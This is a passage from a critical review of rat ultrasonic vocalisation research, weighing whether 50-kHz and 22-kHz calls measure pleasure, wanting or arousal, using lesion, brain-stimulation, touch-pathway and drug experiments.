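In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the current with DAMGO, a drug that activates opioid receptors. They injected it into the ventral tegmental area and confined the rat to the white side of a box for 30 minutes. In another session, they gave the rat salt water and kept it on the black side. The rat could then move freely between the two sides for 15 minutes.

After training, only the rats that had called more after the drug than after salt water spent longer on the drug side than they had before. As with the place preference for tickling, arousal alone does not easily explain this. Some injections may have missed the most sensitive part of the region and so produced neither calls nor a preference, but the calls would still have shown which injections were rewarding.

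The evidence is nevertheless thin. Judging from the published statistics, the group that called more had only six rats and the other had 11. The researchers tested each group for a preference separately and did not compare the two preferences, so they did not show that one was larger.

### Removing dopamine

If the dopamine system helps to produce the calls, damaging it should reduce them. Burgdorf and colleagues tested this in rats that made more than 50 calls in two minutes of tickling. In eight rats, they destroyed tissue in the ventral tegmental area with a strong electric current. In others, they injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, into the bundle of fibres running forward from that area. They also gave undamaged rats either flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, or the antihistamine diphenhydramine. The table shows the effects during tickling, with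 "no change" meaning no statistically significant change.

| Treatment | FM calls | Flat calls | 22-kHz calls | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying tissue with current | fell | no change | no change | no change |
| Toxin | fell | no change | no change | fell |
| Flupenthixol | fell | no change | no change | fell |
| Diphenhydramine | fell | no change | fell | no change |

The first row of the table matters most for the arousal interpretation, which holds that a rat calls less because it is less active. A month after the operation, the damaged rats crossed as many lines on the floor as sham-operated rats and had not lost more weight, but they made fewer FM calls. Their dopamine had fallen to about 66% of the sham level in a sample that included the nucleus accumbens, but had hardly changed in the upper striatum, which is more closely tied to movement.

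Electric current destroys every neuron near the electrode and any fibres passing through, so this experiment alone cannot show that dopamine was responsible. The toxin is more selective and reduced dopamine around the nucleus accumbens to 8.5% of normal, but the rats moved much less and had to be fed by tube. Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. The toxin result is hard to assess because the published statistical test implies 34 rats, while the methods describe 22.

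Flupenthixol also reduced the FM calls that eight rats made during electrical stimulation of the brain. A drugged rat might respond less to tickling for many reasons, such as not noticing the hand or not joining in. Applying a current directly to the brain requires neither, so this result helps to rule out those explanations.

It is less certain that the treatments spared the other types of call. Tickled rats make few flat or 22-kHz calls, so any decrease would be small and hard to detect. Burgdorf and colleagues reply that diphenhydramine significantly reduced 22-kHz calls, which shows that a decrease was detectable. That is a good answer for 22-kHz calls, but none of the four treatments reduced flat calls, so there is no similar evidence that the experiment could have detected a drop in those.

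Diphenhydramine reduced both 22-kHz and FM calls. Burgdorf and colleagues attribute the fall in 22-kHz calls to reduced anxiety, but reduced anxiety might be expected to leave FM calls unchanged or increase them. Antihistamines of this type make people drowsy, and a drowsy rat might make fewer calls of both kinds. A fall in FM calls therefore does not by itself show that a treatment has reduced positive affect. The evidence is stronger when 22-kHz calls and movement stay the same, as they did after the electrical damage.

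### Before and after the current

Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp (2000), in *Anticipation of rewarding electrical brain stimulation evokes ultrasonic vocalization in rats*, found that rats call when they expect stimulation. They stimulated the ventral tegmental area or the lateral hypothalamus every 20 seconds, whatever the rat was doing, and 50-kHz calls increased before the current arrived. Since no current was flowing at that point, these calls could not have been a direct effect of electricity on the muscles or nerves of the larynx. In further experiments, rats called more in response to cues that signalled a chance to self-stimulate.

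Walkey tried to repeat the first of these experiments, in which nine rats had received one-second bursts of stimulation during ten-minute sessions. Walkey used three male rats with electrodes aimed at the *medial forebrain bundle*, a group of nerve fibres that carries many of the connections between the ventral tegmental area and the forebrain. The rats did not consistently call more as the next burst approached, and the rat that self-stimulated most called less. The rats made almost no calls for several seconds after each burst.

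In a second experiment with the same rats, Walkey switched on a light for eight seconds before each burst of stimulation. The interval between bursts varied, so the rats could not predict the next one from time alone. Over four days, the rats made an average of 241 calls a day in the eight-second periods before the light, 286 while it was on and none in the eight seconds after stimulation. Walkey concluded that the calls reflect anticipation and stop once the reward arrives.

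The silence fits the idea that the rats called because they expected stimulation, but the rest of the data gives it little support. Under that explanation, they should have called more once the light was on, but the increase was small and not statistically significant ($p=0.44$). The drop after stimulation was significant ($p=0.022$), but the test compared four daily averages, so it provides little evidence about whether other rats would do the same.

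In *The Effects of Electrical and Optical Stimulation of Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons*, Scardochio, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2015) stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of four male rats while sensors measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Each burst of stimulation contained 24 pulses and lasted less than a second. Both dopamine and 50-kHz calling rose after the bursts, and trills were the most common type of call.

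| Source | Rats | Site | Timing of the current | Effect on calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp | 9, in the first experiment | ventral tegmental area | every 20 seconds | rose beforehand |
| Walkey, first experiment | 3 | medial forebrain bundle | every 20 seconds | no consistent rise beforehand, near silence afterwards |
| Walkey, second experiment | the same 3 | medial forebrain bundle | after a light, at varying intervals | no significant rise during the light, silence afterwards |
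| Scardochio and colleagues | 4 | medial forebrain bundle | every 5 to 6 minutes, without warning | rose afterwards |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. According to Walkey, the 2000 experiment did not analyse the period after stimulation, so its rats might also have fallen silent then. The site of stimulation might also explain some of the disagreement. Current in the ventral tegmental area acts on the cell bodies of dopamine neurons, whereas current in the bundle acts on passing fibres of several kinds, and a small difference in position could change which fibres it reaches.

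Neither point explains why Walkey got the opposite result from Scardochio's group after stimulating the same bundle, but the timing of the stimulation might. Scardochio's rats could not predict the current and had at least five minutes between bursts, while Walkey's received it far more often and could learn when to expect it. The counting periods also differed. Scardochio's group counted calls for 55 seconds after each burst, and Walkey's second experiment counted them for eight, so only Scardochio's count would include calls that started late. But Scardochio and colleagues describe the calls as closely timed to the release of dopamine, so late calls probably do not account for the whole difference.

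The strength of the current may matter too. Scardochio's group used 60 to 120 microamps. Walkey reports 500 microamps in one place but describes testing 50 to 90 in another. A strong current on both sides of the brain could interrupt whatever the rat was doing, including calling, even if the rat found the stimulation rewarding.

Walkey's results deserve less weight than the earlier ones for more basic reasons. Only one of the three rats self-stimulated robustly, so the current may not have been very rewarding for the other two. Walkey could confirm the position of the electrodes in only one brain, and it was not the robust self-stimulator's. Walkey also recorded exactly zero calls after stimulation on all four days, which is so extreme that a recording or detection fault is worth ruling out. Walkey describes the findings as exploratory, but they are another good reason to report calls before,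 during and after a reward separately.

Scardochio's four rats were also an atypical sample. The researchers had operated on eight, and only these four survived with their implants intact. All four had called a great deal in an earlier test with amphetamine. Their results show that stimulation can evoke calls in rats that call readily, but not how often it would do so in rats generally.

### Does a rat enjoy what it presses for?

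Self-stimulation shows that a rat will work for the current, which is evidence of wanting but does not establish liking. Walkey summarises Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge's view that stimulating dopamine pathways mainly increases wanting, while liking depends on small "hotspots" that respond to opioids and to the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. If they are right, the near-perfect match between calls and self-stimulation in the 2007 experiment might reflect wanting rather than liking.

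People who receive similar stimulation give conflicting reports of how it feels. In their 2010 review, Burgdorf, Panksepp and Moskal describe patients of the psychiatrist Robert Heath who repeatedly stimulated their own nucleus accumbens, or an area near the ventral tegmental area, and reported a positive feeling. In a later case, stimulation of the accumbens produced genuine-looking smiles and laughter along with reports of good feeling. Walkey cites a different account of Heath's work, in which depressed patients wanted stimulation of the nearby septal area but did not describe it as explicitly pleasurable. The reports may differ because the electrodes were in different places or because some patients were unable to feel much pleasure. Since people can want stimulation without calling it pleasant, we can't tell from a rat's lever pressing alone whether the rat finds the stimulation pleasant.

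Burgdorf and colleagues took the procedure for their toxin experiment from Berridge and Terry Robinson, who had found in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine left still made normal facial reactions to sweet tastes. Many researchers treat those reactions as a sign of liking. The same kind of damage that reduces FM calls therefore seems to leave the enjoyment of sweetness intact, so a rat that stopped making FM calls after losing dopamine might still enjoy its food.

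A second experiment by Scardochio and colleagues counts against concluding from this that FM calls simply measure wanting. They used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In some sessions the rats had to respond to receive the light, and in others it came regardless. At first the rats called about as much as rats do after stimulant drugs. Within 30 minutes their calling had fallen almost to zero, but when they had to respond for the light, they kept doing so throughout the two-hour session.

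If the calls measured wanting, and the rats still wanted the stimulation after half an hour, they should have kept calling. Scardochio and colleagues suggest that trills might distinguish positive affect from mere reinforcement, the tendency of an event to make an animal repeat whatever led to it. On this view, the rats kept working for a stimulus that no longer felt especially good. But calling also declines during ordinary recording sessions, and the rats may have grown used to the stimulation or tired of calling. Their responses could also have become habitual, in which case their persistence would be poor evidence of wanting. Researchers could test for fatigue by unexpectedly changing the stimulation late in the session. If the calls returned immediately, fatigue would be an unlikely explanation for the silence.

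The optogenetic experiment shows that activating dopamine neurons is not enough to keep a rat calling. An hour into a session, the rats were still working steadily for a reward but were nearly silent. The 81% sensitivity from the 2007 experiment, where the researchers used short bursts of current, therefore can't be assumed to hold throughout a long session.

Burgdorf, Panksepp and Moskal reject a sharp choice between wanting and feeling good. They distinguish *incentive salience*, which makes reward-related sights and sounds stand out, from "seeking", a broader state that includes the urge to act and eager anticipation. If eager anticipation is itself pleasant, calls made while waiting for a reward would be evidence of positive affect. However, people can also crave something without enjoying the craving, so the calls would have to differ between pleasant anticipation and unpleasant craving.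 Stimulation experiments have not tested whether they do.

Other researchers differ on how far the calls reflect wanting or liking. Brudzynski interprets FM calls, especially trills, as an expression of pleasure. In *Attribution and Expression of Incentive Salience Are Differentially Signaled by Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, Brenes and Schwarting (2014) trained rats to expect food while varying their hunger, how appealing the food was and whether it kept arriving. Cues for food evoked 50-kHz calls, which the researchers took as a sign of incentive motivation, a form of wanting.

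Walkey's third experiment did not detect such an effect. Twelve hungry rats saw a flashing light for five seconds before each sugar pellet, 15 times a day. Walkey excluded six because they hardly called. In the final six days, the other six did not call significantly more after the light came on ($p=0.48$) or after the pellet arrived ($p=0.82$), although they evidently wanted the pellets, since they were often already waiting at the feeder. Either wanting a small pellet is not enough to make most rats call, or the effect was too small to detect in six animals.

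Total calling did rise, from about 3 calls per session in the first three days to about 17 in the last three. Walkey thinks this may be because the rats became used to the box. The statistical test also treated repeated sessions from the same rat as independent, and used 24 observations for each period, although six rats over three days would provide only 18.

These experiments best fit the view that FM calls are a sign of excited anticipation, which often accompanies wanting but can fade while the rat continues to work. They give little support for using the number of calls to measure how much a rat enjoys a reward it already has.

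### From touch to call

Stimulating the reward system bypasses the senses. Other experiments have traced signals from a rat's skin through the spinal cord and brain to find where they trigger calls. Knowing this matters when using calls to measure feeling, because damage near the start of the path could change what the rat feels, not just whether it can call.

In 2016 Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht studied the part of the cortex that receives touch from a rat's trunk. Many neurons there fired strongly during tickling, and electrical stimulation of the deeper layers made rats call even when nobody was touching them. This region can therefore help drive the calls, but it may not be essential for the playful state behind them. Panksepp and colleagues had earlier removed the cortex from newborn rats, and the animals still played when older, though not entirely normally.

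Tickling is a difficult way to study touch, because the experimenter also turns the rat over, which affects its balance, vision and sense of where its limbs are. *Dorsal column pathway is involved in tactile reward-induced affective 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations* (Shimoju, 2025) used rhythmic stroking instead. The experimenter held the rat gently by the skin of its back and stroked its belly once a second, or slightly faster, for 30 seconds. This produces many 50-kHz calls without large changes in posture.

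Shimoju cut the *dorsal columns*, bundles of fibres in the spinal cord that carry fine touch to the brain, in eight male rats. Another eight had a sham operation that left the cord intact. The cut was in the upper back, so it affected touch from the belly but not from the head or forelimbs. A week later, the rats with cut columns called less, both during and after stroking:

| Measure in rats with cut dorsal columns | Before surgery | After surgery |
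|---|---|---|
| Calls with overtones, during stroking | 20.9 | 4.6 |
| Split calls, during stroking | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Flat calls, during stroking | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Trills, complex calls and step-up calls, after stroking | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Time to approach the hand, after stroking | 2.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

The sham-operated rats approached the hand slightly faster after surgery than before, so the operation itself does not explain the slower approach. The rats with cut columns sometimes slipped on their hind feet, which might have delayed them a little, but the time they spent walking and running did not fall significantly.

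A cut that blocks touch should reduce the calls whether they express pleasure or are a reflex to being stroked. The calls made after stroking are more informative, because the hand was no longer touching the rat. These FM calls fell by half, and the rats became less willing to return to the hand, as we would expect if the stroking had become less rewarding. The remaining calls suggest that other pathways, such as those for cruder touch and pressure, also contribute.

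Whether cutting the dorsal columns appears to spare flat calls depends on how researchers sort the calls. A later paper, *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus* (Shimoju, 2026), describes the calls with overtones as mostly flat in pitch. A laboratory that used only the categories "flat" and "FM" could count them as flat and conclude that cutting the dorsal columns sharply reduces flat calls.

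The 2026 experiment targeted the next stage of the pathway, the *ventral posterolateral nucleus*, a part of the thalamus that relays fine touch signals from the trunk to the cortex. Shimoju temporarily silenced this nucleus in ten male rats with muscimol, a drug that mimics one of the brain's main inhibitory chemicals. Each rat also received salt water on another day.

The rats almost stopped approaching the hand after muscimol silenced the relay. Their average time to reach it rose from 1.4 to 28.0 seconds, close to the 30-second limit, while salt water made no significant difference. Their calling did not fall. They averaged 69 calls during stroking before the muscimol and 91 afterwards, compared with 75 and 88 on the day they received salt water. They kept calling after the stroking ended, and they walked and reared about as much as before.

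In tickling experiments, the rats that call most usually approach the hand fastest, but this experiment shows that calling and approach are not interchangeable measures. A researcher who looked only at approach would conclude that the rats no longer found stroking rewarding, yet their calls did not change.

In Shimoju's interpretation, silencing the relay spared positive emotion but impaired the pursuit of reward. If so, the calls would look more like a sign of liking than of wanting. But Shimoju also suggests that the rats may still have been motivated to seek the hand and lacked the attention to direct themselves towards it. In that case, both wanting and liking could have survived, and the calls might reflect either. Testing whether the same rats would still approach food could help to separate these explanations. If they hurried to a dish but ignored the hand, a general problem with directing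 movement would be unlikely.

If muscimol blocked most of the touch signals on their way to the cortex, the rats must have been calling because of signals that took another route. The silencing may have been incomplete, although dye injected in the same volume spread mainly through the target area. Shimoju proposes that touch signals branch off in the brainstem, before they reach the thalamus, which would explain why cutting the dorsal columns reduced the calls but silencing the relay did not. The proposal also fits Ishiyama and Brecht's results, because stimulating the cortex could trigger calls even if stroking normally triggers them by a lower route.

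One likely destination for that route is the *periaqueductal grey*, a midbrain region that helps control vocalisation in many mammals. In 2023 Natalie Gloveli and colleagues found that blocking activity there interfered with rats' responses to tickling and with their play. The effect on play suggests that the region does more than control vocalisation.

The periaqueductal grey is close to the vocal muscles in the pathway that produces calls, so if damage there silenced a rat, it would be hard to tell whether the rat had lost the feeling or only the ability to call. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus reduced 22-kHz calls in shocked rats but not their freezing, which suggests that calls can decrease even when fear does not. A similar test for tickling would silence the periaqueductal grey only while a rat was being tickled, then let the region recover and see whether the rat chose the place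 where it had been tickled. If it did, despite having made no calls there, the tickling would have been rewarding even without them.

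## Testing the calls with drugs

An electrode affects one spot in the brain, whereas a drug affects particular types of receptor. Researchers can also test, separately from the calls, whether rats seek or avoid a drug. If 50-kHz calls reflect positive feeling, a drug that rats seek should increase them, and a drug that rats avoid should reduce them or increase 22-kHz calls. Blocking the receptors through which a drug acts should undo its effect on the calls.

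Blocking a receptor can show which brain chemicals the calls depend on, but the same chemical could drive calling and reward separately. Comparing many drugs is a stricter test, because if the calls are a general measure of reward, they should respond to rewarding drugs whatever their chemistry. In either test, a drug might also change calling through its effects on breathing, alertness or movement.

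### Amphetamine and dopamine

Amphetamine makes neurons release dopamine and noradrenaline, a related chemical involved in alertness. In 2001 Burgdorf and colleagues injected amphetamine directly into the nucleus accumbens, and 50-kHz calling rose roughly 35-fold. The increase was this large partly because rats call so little when nothing is happening. In one of Wright's experiments, undrugged rats made fewer than three calls a minute.

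In *Amphetamine-induced 50 kHz calls from rat nucleus accumbens*, Thompson, Leonard and Brudzynski (2006) found that amphetamine increased calls mainly when they injected it into the shell, the outer part of the accumbens, and less when they injected it into the core. Between 1 and 20 micrograms, larger doses produced more calls but did not change how the calls sounded.

Dopamine acts on two families of receptors, D1 and D2. When Thompson and colleagues blocked either family at the injection site before giving amphetamine, the drug no longer increased calling, so the effect seems to need both. One D2 blocker, haloperidol, did not prevent the effect and even increased calls when given alone. The researchers point out that haloperidol also raises dopamine levels in the accumbens. When Wright gave haloperidol to the whole body, it suppressed the calls that amphetamine produced, so the same drug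 can increase or reduce calling depending on where it acts.

Lawson, Flores and colleagues (2021) tested the calls without dopamine blockers in *Nucleus Accumbens Chemogenetic Inhibition Suppresses Amphetamine-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Male and Female Rats*. They gave accumbens neurons an engineered receptor so that another drug could temporarily quieten them. When the neurons were quietened, amphetamine produced fewer calls in both sexes.

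### Carbachol and the two-system theory

Carbachol imitates the brain chemical acetylcholine. Brudzynski (1994), in *Ultrasonic vocalization induced by intracerebral carbachol in rats*, injected it at many sites in the front half of the brain. The drug produced 22-kHz calls only when injected into a limited area around the front of the hypothalamus and near the septum, a region close to the midline. Salt water and handling did not produce the calls, and atropine, which blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors, counteracted carbachol's effect.

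The response grew with the dose over a 32-fold range. The dose that produced half the maximum response, called the ED50, was 0.73 micrograms. In the simplest dose-response curve, the response $E$ to a dose $D$ is

$$E = E_{\max}\,\frac{D}{D+ED_{50}}$$

On such a curve, 0.73 micrograms would give half the maximum and 2.9 micrograms would give 80% of it. Higher doses made the calls louder but did not change their pitch, and produced fewer calls of 100 to 150 ms and more of 300 to 400 ms. Counting calls alone could miss part of this response. Brudzynski considered the length of individual calls a sensitive index of the response's strength.

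In Brudzynski's theory, two opposed systems of neurons run forward from the brainstem. One starts in the *laterodorsal tegmental nucleus*, releases acetylcholine, and triggers anxiety along with 22-kHz calls. The other starts in the ventral tegmental area, releases dopamine, and triggers a pleasurable state along with 50-kHz calls.

Brudzynski, Iku and Harness (2011), in *Activity of cholinergic neurons in the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus*, looked for activity in the acetylcholine system. They made rats call with either an air puff or carbachol, then stained their brains for a protein that marks recently active cells. Rats that called for a long time had about 2.5 times as many active acetylcholine neurons in this nucleus as rats that called little or not at all. A neighbouring nucleus showed no significant increase. But acetylcholine neurons made up only 2.3% of the active cells, and the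 staining cannot show whether the activity caused the calls or resulted from them.

Carbachol might also trigger the calls without making the rat anxious. Researchers could check this by pairing carbachol injections with one side of a box and seeing whether rats later avoid that side.

If the two systems oppose each other, weakening the dopamine system might strengthen the response to carbachol. Silkstone and Brudzynski (2019), in *Dissimilar interaction between dopaminergic and cholinergic systems in the initiation of emission*, tested this by giving rats haloperidol, or injecting the D2 blocker raclopride into the accumbens, before carbachol. Neither drug changed the number of 22-kHz calls. Earlier experiments had found that drugs that mimic dopamine reduce these calls, so the opposition may work in only one direction. Alternatively, carbachol may have already suppressed the dopamine system,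 so that blocking it had little further effect.

In the same experiment, after about 300 seconds of 22-kHz calling, as the response to carbachol was fading, the rats began to make 50-kHz calls, mostly FM ones. Rats that had made more 22-kHz calls made proportionally more of these 50-kHz calls, and both dopamine blockers prevented the 50-kHz calls. Silkstone and Brudzynski interpret them as a rebound into the opposite emotional state, something like relief. Long bouts of amphetamine-induced calling produced no rebound into 22-kHz calls.

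If this interpretation is right, FM calls can follow directly from a bad experience. A researcher who started recording five minutes after an unpleasant event might wrongly conclude that the rat had enjoyed it.

### Drugs that rats avoid, and withdrawal

In *Evaluation of rat ultrasonic vocalizations as predictors of the conditioned aversive effects of drugs*, Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp (2001) tested whether calls reveal which drugs rats dislike. They used naloxone, which blocks opioids, and lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats received the drug in one compartment and salt water in another, over three 50-minute sessions. The researchers later recorded the rats for 15 minutes with access to both compartments.

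Rats gave more 22-kHz calls in the compartment where they had received either drug than did control rats given only salt water. Rats given high doses also avoided that compartment and gave fewer 50-kHz calls. In a second experiment, the researchers confined rats to the compartment linked with a high dose and found the same changes in calling, so these changes did not depend on where the rats chose to spend their time.

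The rats were recorded in a place they associated with the drug, not while under its influence, so its immediate effects on breathing or movement cannot explain the calls. But both drugs were unpleasant and were compared only with salt water, so the experiment could not show whether a place linked with an equally powerful but pleasant drug would also increase 22-kHz calls.

A fall in 50-kHz calls alone is weaker evidence that a drug is unpleasant. Wright notes that D2 blockers generally don't make rats prefer or avoid the place where they received the drug. Yet every tested dose of raclopride, a D2 blocker, reduced calls in rats that had received no amphetamine.

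Drugs that reduce anxiety are another test of 22-kHz calls. Simola's *Rat ultrasonic vocalizations and behavioral neuropharmacology* describes experiments in which rats call in a chamber where they previously received shocks. Diazepam and buspirone, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, reduce these calls, while a drug that provokes anxiety increases them. However, diazepam often works only at doses close to those that make rats drowsy, and some related drugs are much less effective. Researchers therefore need a separate test for drowsiness before they can take fewer calls as a sign that a rat is calmer.

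Withdrawal is a useful test because a rewarding drug leaves the animal in a bad state when it wears off. Simola cites experiments in which stressed rats gave many 22-kHz calls during withdrawal from diazepam, cocaine, alcohol or opioids. This fits a negative state, but the rats were also under stress, so withdrawal may have amplified their response to the stress rather than caused the calls by itself.

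Rats can also give 50-kHz calls during withdrawal. In another experiment that Simola describes, rats that were no longer receiving a drug made these calls when they returned to the place where they used to get it. The calls were more frequent and lasted longer after morphine than after amphetamine, MDMA (ecstasy) or nicotine. Simola interprets them as a sign of desire for the drug, which a rat might feel even while in a bad state.

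### Blocking the calls that precede food

*Dopamine D1 and μ-opioid receptor antagonism blocks anticipatory 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations* (Buck, Vendruscolo and colleagues, 2014) tested whether calls made before a natural reward depend on dopamine and opioid signalling. In each of 24 sessions, eight hungry male rats saw a dim light for two minutes and then had five minutes to eat chocolate-flavoured pellets. Their calling during the light increased over the sessions. It did not increase in eight other rats that saw the light but received no pellets, so the rise probably depended on learning to expect food.

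Rats that called more also ate more, with a correlation of 0.74. But with only eight rats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.95, so the link could be anything from very weak to very strong.

The researchers then gave the rats a D1 blocker or the opioid blocker naltrexone half an hour before recording. They had expected only the D1 blocker to reduce the calls, on the view that dopamine drives the pursuit of food while opioids affect how good it tastes. Both drugs reduced them:

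| Drug | Doses that reduced calls | Doses that reduced eating |
|---|---|---|
| D1 blocker (SCH 23390) | 0.02 mg/kg, the highest tested | none |
| Naltrexone | 0.03, 0.13, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mg/kg, but not 0.06 | 0.5 and 1 mg/kg |

At several doses, the rats called less but ate as much as before. They could evidently still move and still wanted the food, so neither paralysis nor a loss of appetite explains the drop in calling. But a rat can be less excited beforehand and still eat a normal amount, and Buck and colleagues did not measure movement while the light was on. In the chocolate experiment by Murata and colleagues, naloxone reduced both calling and eating, which made its effect harder to interpret.

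Trills, the subtype researchers most often link to pleasure, did not increase significantly as the rats learned to expect food. The overall increase in calls came from flat calls and other FM calls. Buck and colleagues suggest that they may have had too few rats to detect a rise in trills, or that waiting for food may not be a positive experience. A hungry rat may well find the wait frustrating.

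### Morphine

Morphine is the clearest exception to the rule that rewarding drugs increase calling. Wright, Deng and Clarke (2012) gave male rats morphine at doses that were rewarding and made them more active, but the drug did not increase 50-kHz calls or change the mix of subtypes. They used amphetamine to check that the rats could call more and that the equipment could record the increase.

Banjac, Elersič and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Differential effects of amphetamine on ultrasonic vocalizations and locomotor activity*. They gave 72 male rats amphetamine, morphine or salt water, with 12 rats from each of two strains in each group. Amphetamine increased calling, but morphine did not, even after four doses. They note that repeated morphine has increased calling in some other experiments, so its effect may depend on the dose and the rat's history.

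Simola reports that MDMA and nicotine, which are also rewarding, do not increase calling right after a dose either. One explanation is that amphetamine and cocaine release far more dopamine in the accumbens shell than other rewarding drugs do. In that case, the number of calls after a dose would mainly reflect the drug's effect on dopamine, not how good it makes the rat feel.

Even this explanation is incomplete. Cocaine works largely by stopping neurons from taking dopamine and noradrenaline back up after releasing them. Wright gave rats one drug that does this for dopamine and another that does it for noradrenaline. Neither drug significantly increased calling, and nor did the two together.

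### Cocaine one day and heroin the next

In *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations*, Adamatzky, Collins and colleagues (2025) compared two rewarding drugs in the same rats. They fitted 24 male rats with tubes leading into a vein. In three-hour sessions, the rats pressed a lever for cocaine one day and heroin the next.

Over six sessions with each drug, the rats took increasing amounts, but their 50-kHz calling did not change significantly. They took most of the drug and made most of their calls in the first ten minutes of a session. Those calls could reflect expectation, the drug itself or the excitement of entering the box. Sessions in which the lever delivered only salt water would have helped separate these explanations.

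The researchers then reduced the dose in each infusion about 31-fold over seven sessions per drug. As the heroin got weaker, the rats took more infusions, but their FM calls fell and then levelled off. If the calls measured how hard a rat was trying to get heroin, they should have increased. The fall fits better with the calls reflecting how strongly the drug affects the rat. Because the doses always went from high to low, the rats might have called less just because time had passed, but their calling had been stable in the earlier sessions, when the dose stayed the same.

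Next, the rats had to press more and more times for each infusion. The point at which a rat gives up, its *breakpoint*, is a common measure of motivation. Naltrexone lowered both the breakpoint and the number of 50-kHz calls in rats working for heroin, but changed neither significantly in rats working for cocaine. Breakpoints did not correlate with calls on any day. But with about ten rats per drug, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.63 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

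Adamatzky and colleagues conclude that the rats were similarly motivated to take the two drugs but the drugs affected their feelings differently. The evidence for a difference in feeling is weak. The number of calls did not differ significantly between cocaine and heroin during training or as the doses fell. The contrast after naltrexone comes from separate tests of each drug, and the change in 50-kHz calls across the cocaine sessions was close to significance ($p = 0.078$). The mismatch between effort and calling as the heroin dose fell is more convincing, because both measures came from the same rats in the same sessions.

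### Ranking the drugs

Drugs are hard to rank by reward because a large dose of one can be more rewarding than a small dose of another. The table below therefore gives the same reward rank to all the drugs that rats seek, and puts the two they avoid at the bottom. Most of the information about calls comes from Simola. Amphetamine ranks first for calling because *Inter-individual differences in serotonin and glutamate co-transmission reflect differentiation in context-induced conditioned calls* describes it as the most potent drug trigger of 50-kHz calls. Heroin ranks below cocaine because Adamatzky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rats tested outside their home cage called more for cocaine than for heroin.

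| Drug | Reward rank | Calling rank soon after a dose | 50-kHz calls later, in the place linked with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | 1= | 1 | rose |
| Cocaine | 1= | 2 | rose |
| Heroin | 1= | 3 | no comparable result |
| MDMA | 1= | 4= (no rise) | rose |
| Nicotine | 1= | 4= (no rise) | rose |
| Morphine | 1= | 4= (no rise) | rose, and lasted longest |
| Naloxone | 7= | not ranked | fell after high doses |
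| Lithium chloride | 7= | not ranked | fell after high doses |

The ranks agree poorly for calls made soon after a dose. Only three of the six rewarding drugs reliably increase these calls, so using a rise in calls to test whether a drug is rewarding would miss half of the rewarding drugs in this small set. Heroin and morphine have similar effects on the brain but different calling ranks, possibly because rats gave themselves the heroin and could anticipate each infusion, whereas experimenters injected the morphine.

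Calls made later, in the place linked with the drug, are a much better guide to whether the drug is rewarding. They rose for all five rewarding drugs that have results and fell for both drugs that rats avoid. These results come from different laboratories and procedures, so this perfect separation may not hold for other drugs. The results still suggest that 50-kHz calls are better at showing what a rat has learned to expect from a drug than how the drug makes it feel at the time.

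### Can the mix of subtypes do better?

Amphetamine changes which calls rats make as well as how many. In one of Wright's experiments, trills made up 23% of calls after salt water and 46% after amphetamine. Blocking D1 receptors reduced the share of trills, as did several D2 blockers. If trills mark drug-induced pleasure, their share might be a better measure of it than the total number of calls.

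Other results do not support this. Simola cites experiments in which amphetamine, methamphetamine or morphine left the number of trills unchanged or reduced it. In the experiment by Banjac and colleagues, amphetamine made both strains of rat far more likely to trill, even though one strain drinks less sugar water than usual and may have a reduced capacity for pleasure.

A call type's share of the total can also mislead, because it can rise even when rats make fewer calls of that type. In Wright's experiments, raclopride increased the share of flat calls after amphetamine from 13% to 33% but sharply reduced the total number of calls. If the total fell from 60 calls a minute to 15, to use invented figures, flat calls would drop from about eight a minute to five. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers and shares.

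### Do stimulants only make rats more active?

Amphetamine makes rats run around, and that alone might make them call more. In *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls Differentially Impacts Vocal, Heart-Rate, and Motor Response in Rats*, rats that heard recorded calls moved more when they called more.

However, several drug experiments show that making a rat more active is not enough to make it call more. Wright and colleagues gave rats doses of morphine that increased movement but not calling. Banjac and colleagues found that Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain used to model depression, moved more after their first dose of amphetamine but did not call more until after the fourth. In ordinary Wistar rats, movement increased significantly between the first and fourth doses, but calling did not.

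A drug can also reduce movement without reducing calls. Wright gave rats amphetamine with a high dose of sulpiride, another D2 blocker. The rats moved less than they did on amphetamine alone, but called as much and made the same mix of subtypes. This is strong evidence that running does not cause the calls, though the rats could still have been highly aroused.

Rats given sulpiride kept calling, which is also a problem for the idea that the calls measure reward. Wright points to earlier work in which a comparable dose stopped rats from learning to prefer a place where they had received amphetamine. Clozapine, which also blocks dopamine receptors, abolished the calls that amphetamine produces, but in other researchers' work it did not prevent the place preference. Clozapine might have silenced the rats by sedating them, but sedation cannot explain the sulpiride result.

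These comparisons combine results from different laboratories, and place preference depends on memory as well as reward. A more direct test would be to give the same rats amphetamine with and without sulpiride, record their calls and movement, and later let them choose between the places where they had received each treatment. If the rats had called equally often during both treatments but preferred the place where they had received amphetamine alone, the number of calls would not have reflected a difference in reward.

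## Comparing the calls with other measures of feeling

Researchers often describe tickling as pleasant because rats make 50-kHz calls during it. If that were the only evidence that tickling is pleasant, they could not use tickling to show that the calls indicate positive feeling. They need a measure of feeling that does not depend on the calls.

Another measure of feeling is how quickly a rat returns to a person's hand, but arousal can affect this speed too. Two other tests rely on how feelings influence memory and judgement.

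### A choice between two rewarded materials

The *affective bias test* measures whether a rat later favours something it learned about while in a particular state.

1. The rat goes through the event of interest, such as tickling. It then digs in one material, A, and finds food.
2. On another day, the rat has a control experience instead. It then digs in a different material, B, and finds the same food.
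3. The experimenter repeats both kinds of session, so that the rat has found food equally often in each material.
4. The experimenter offers A and B together and records which one the rat digs in over a series of trials.

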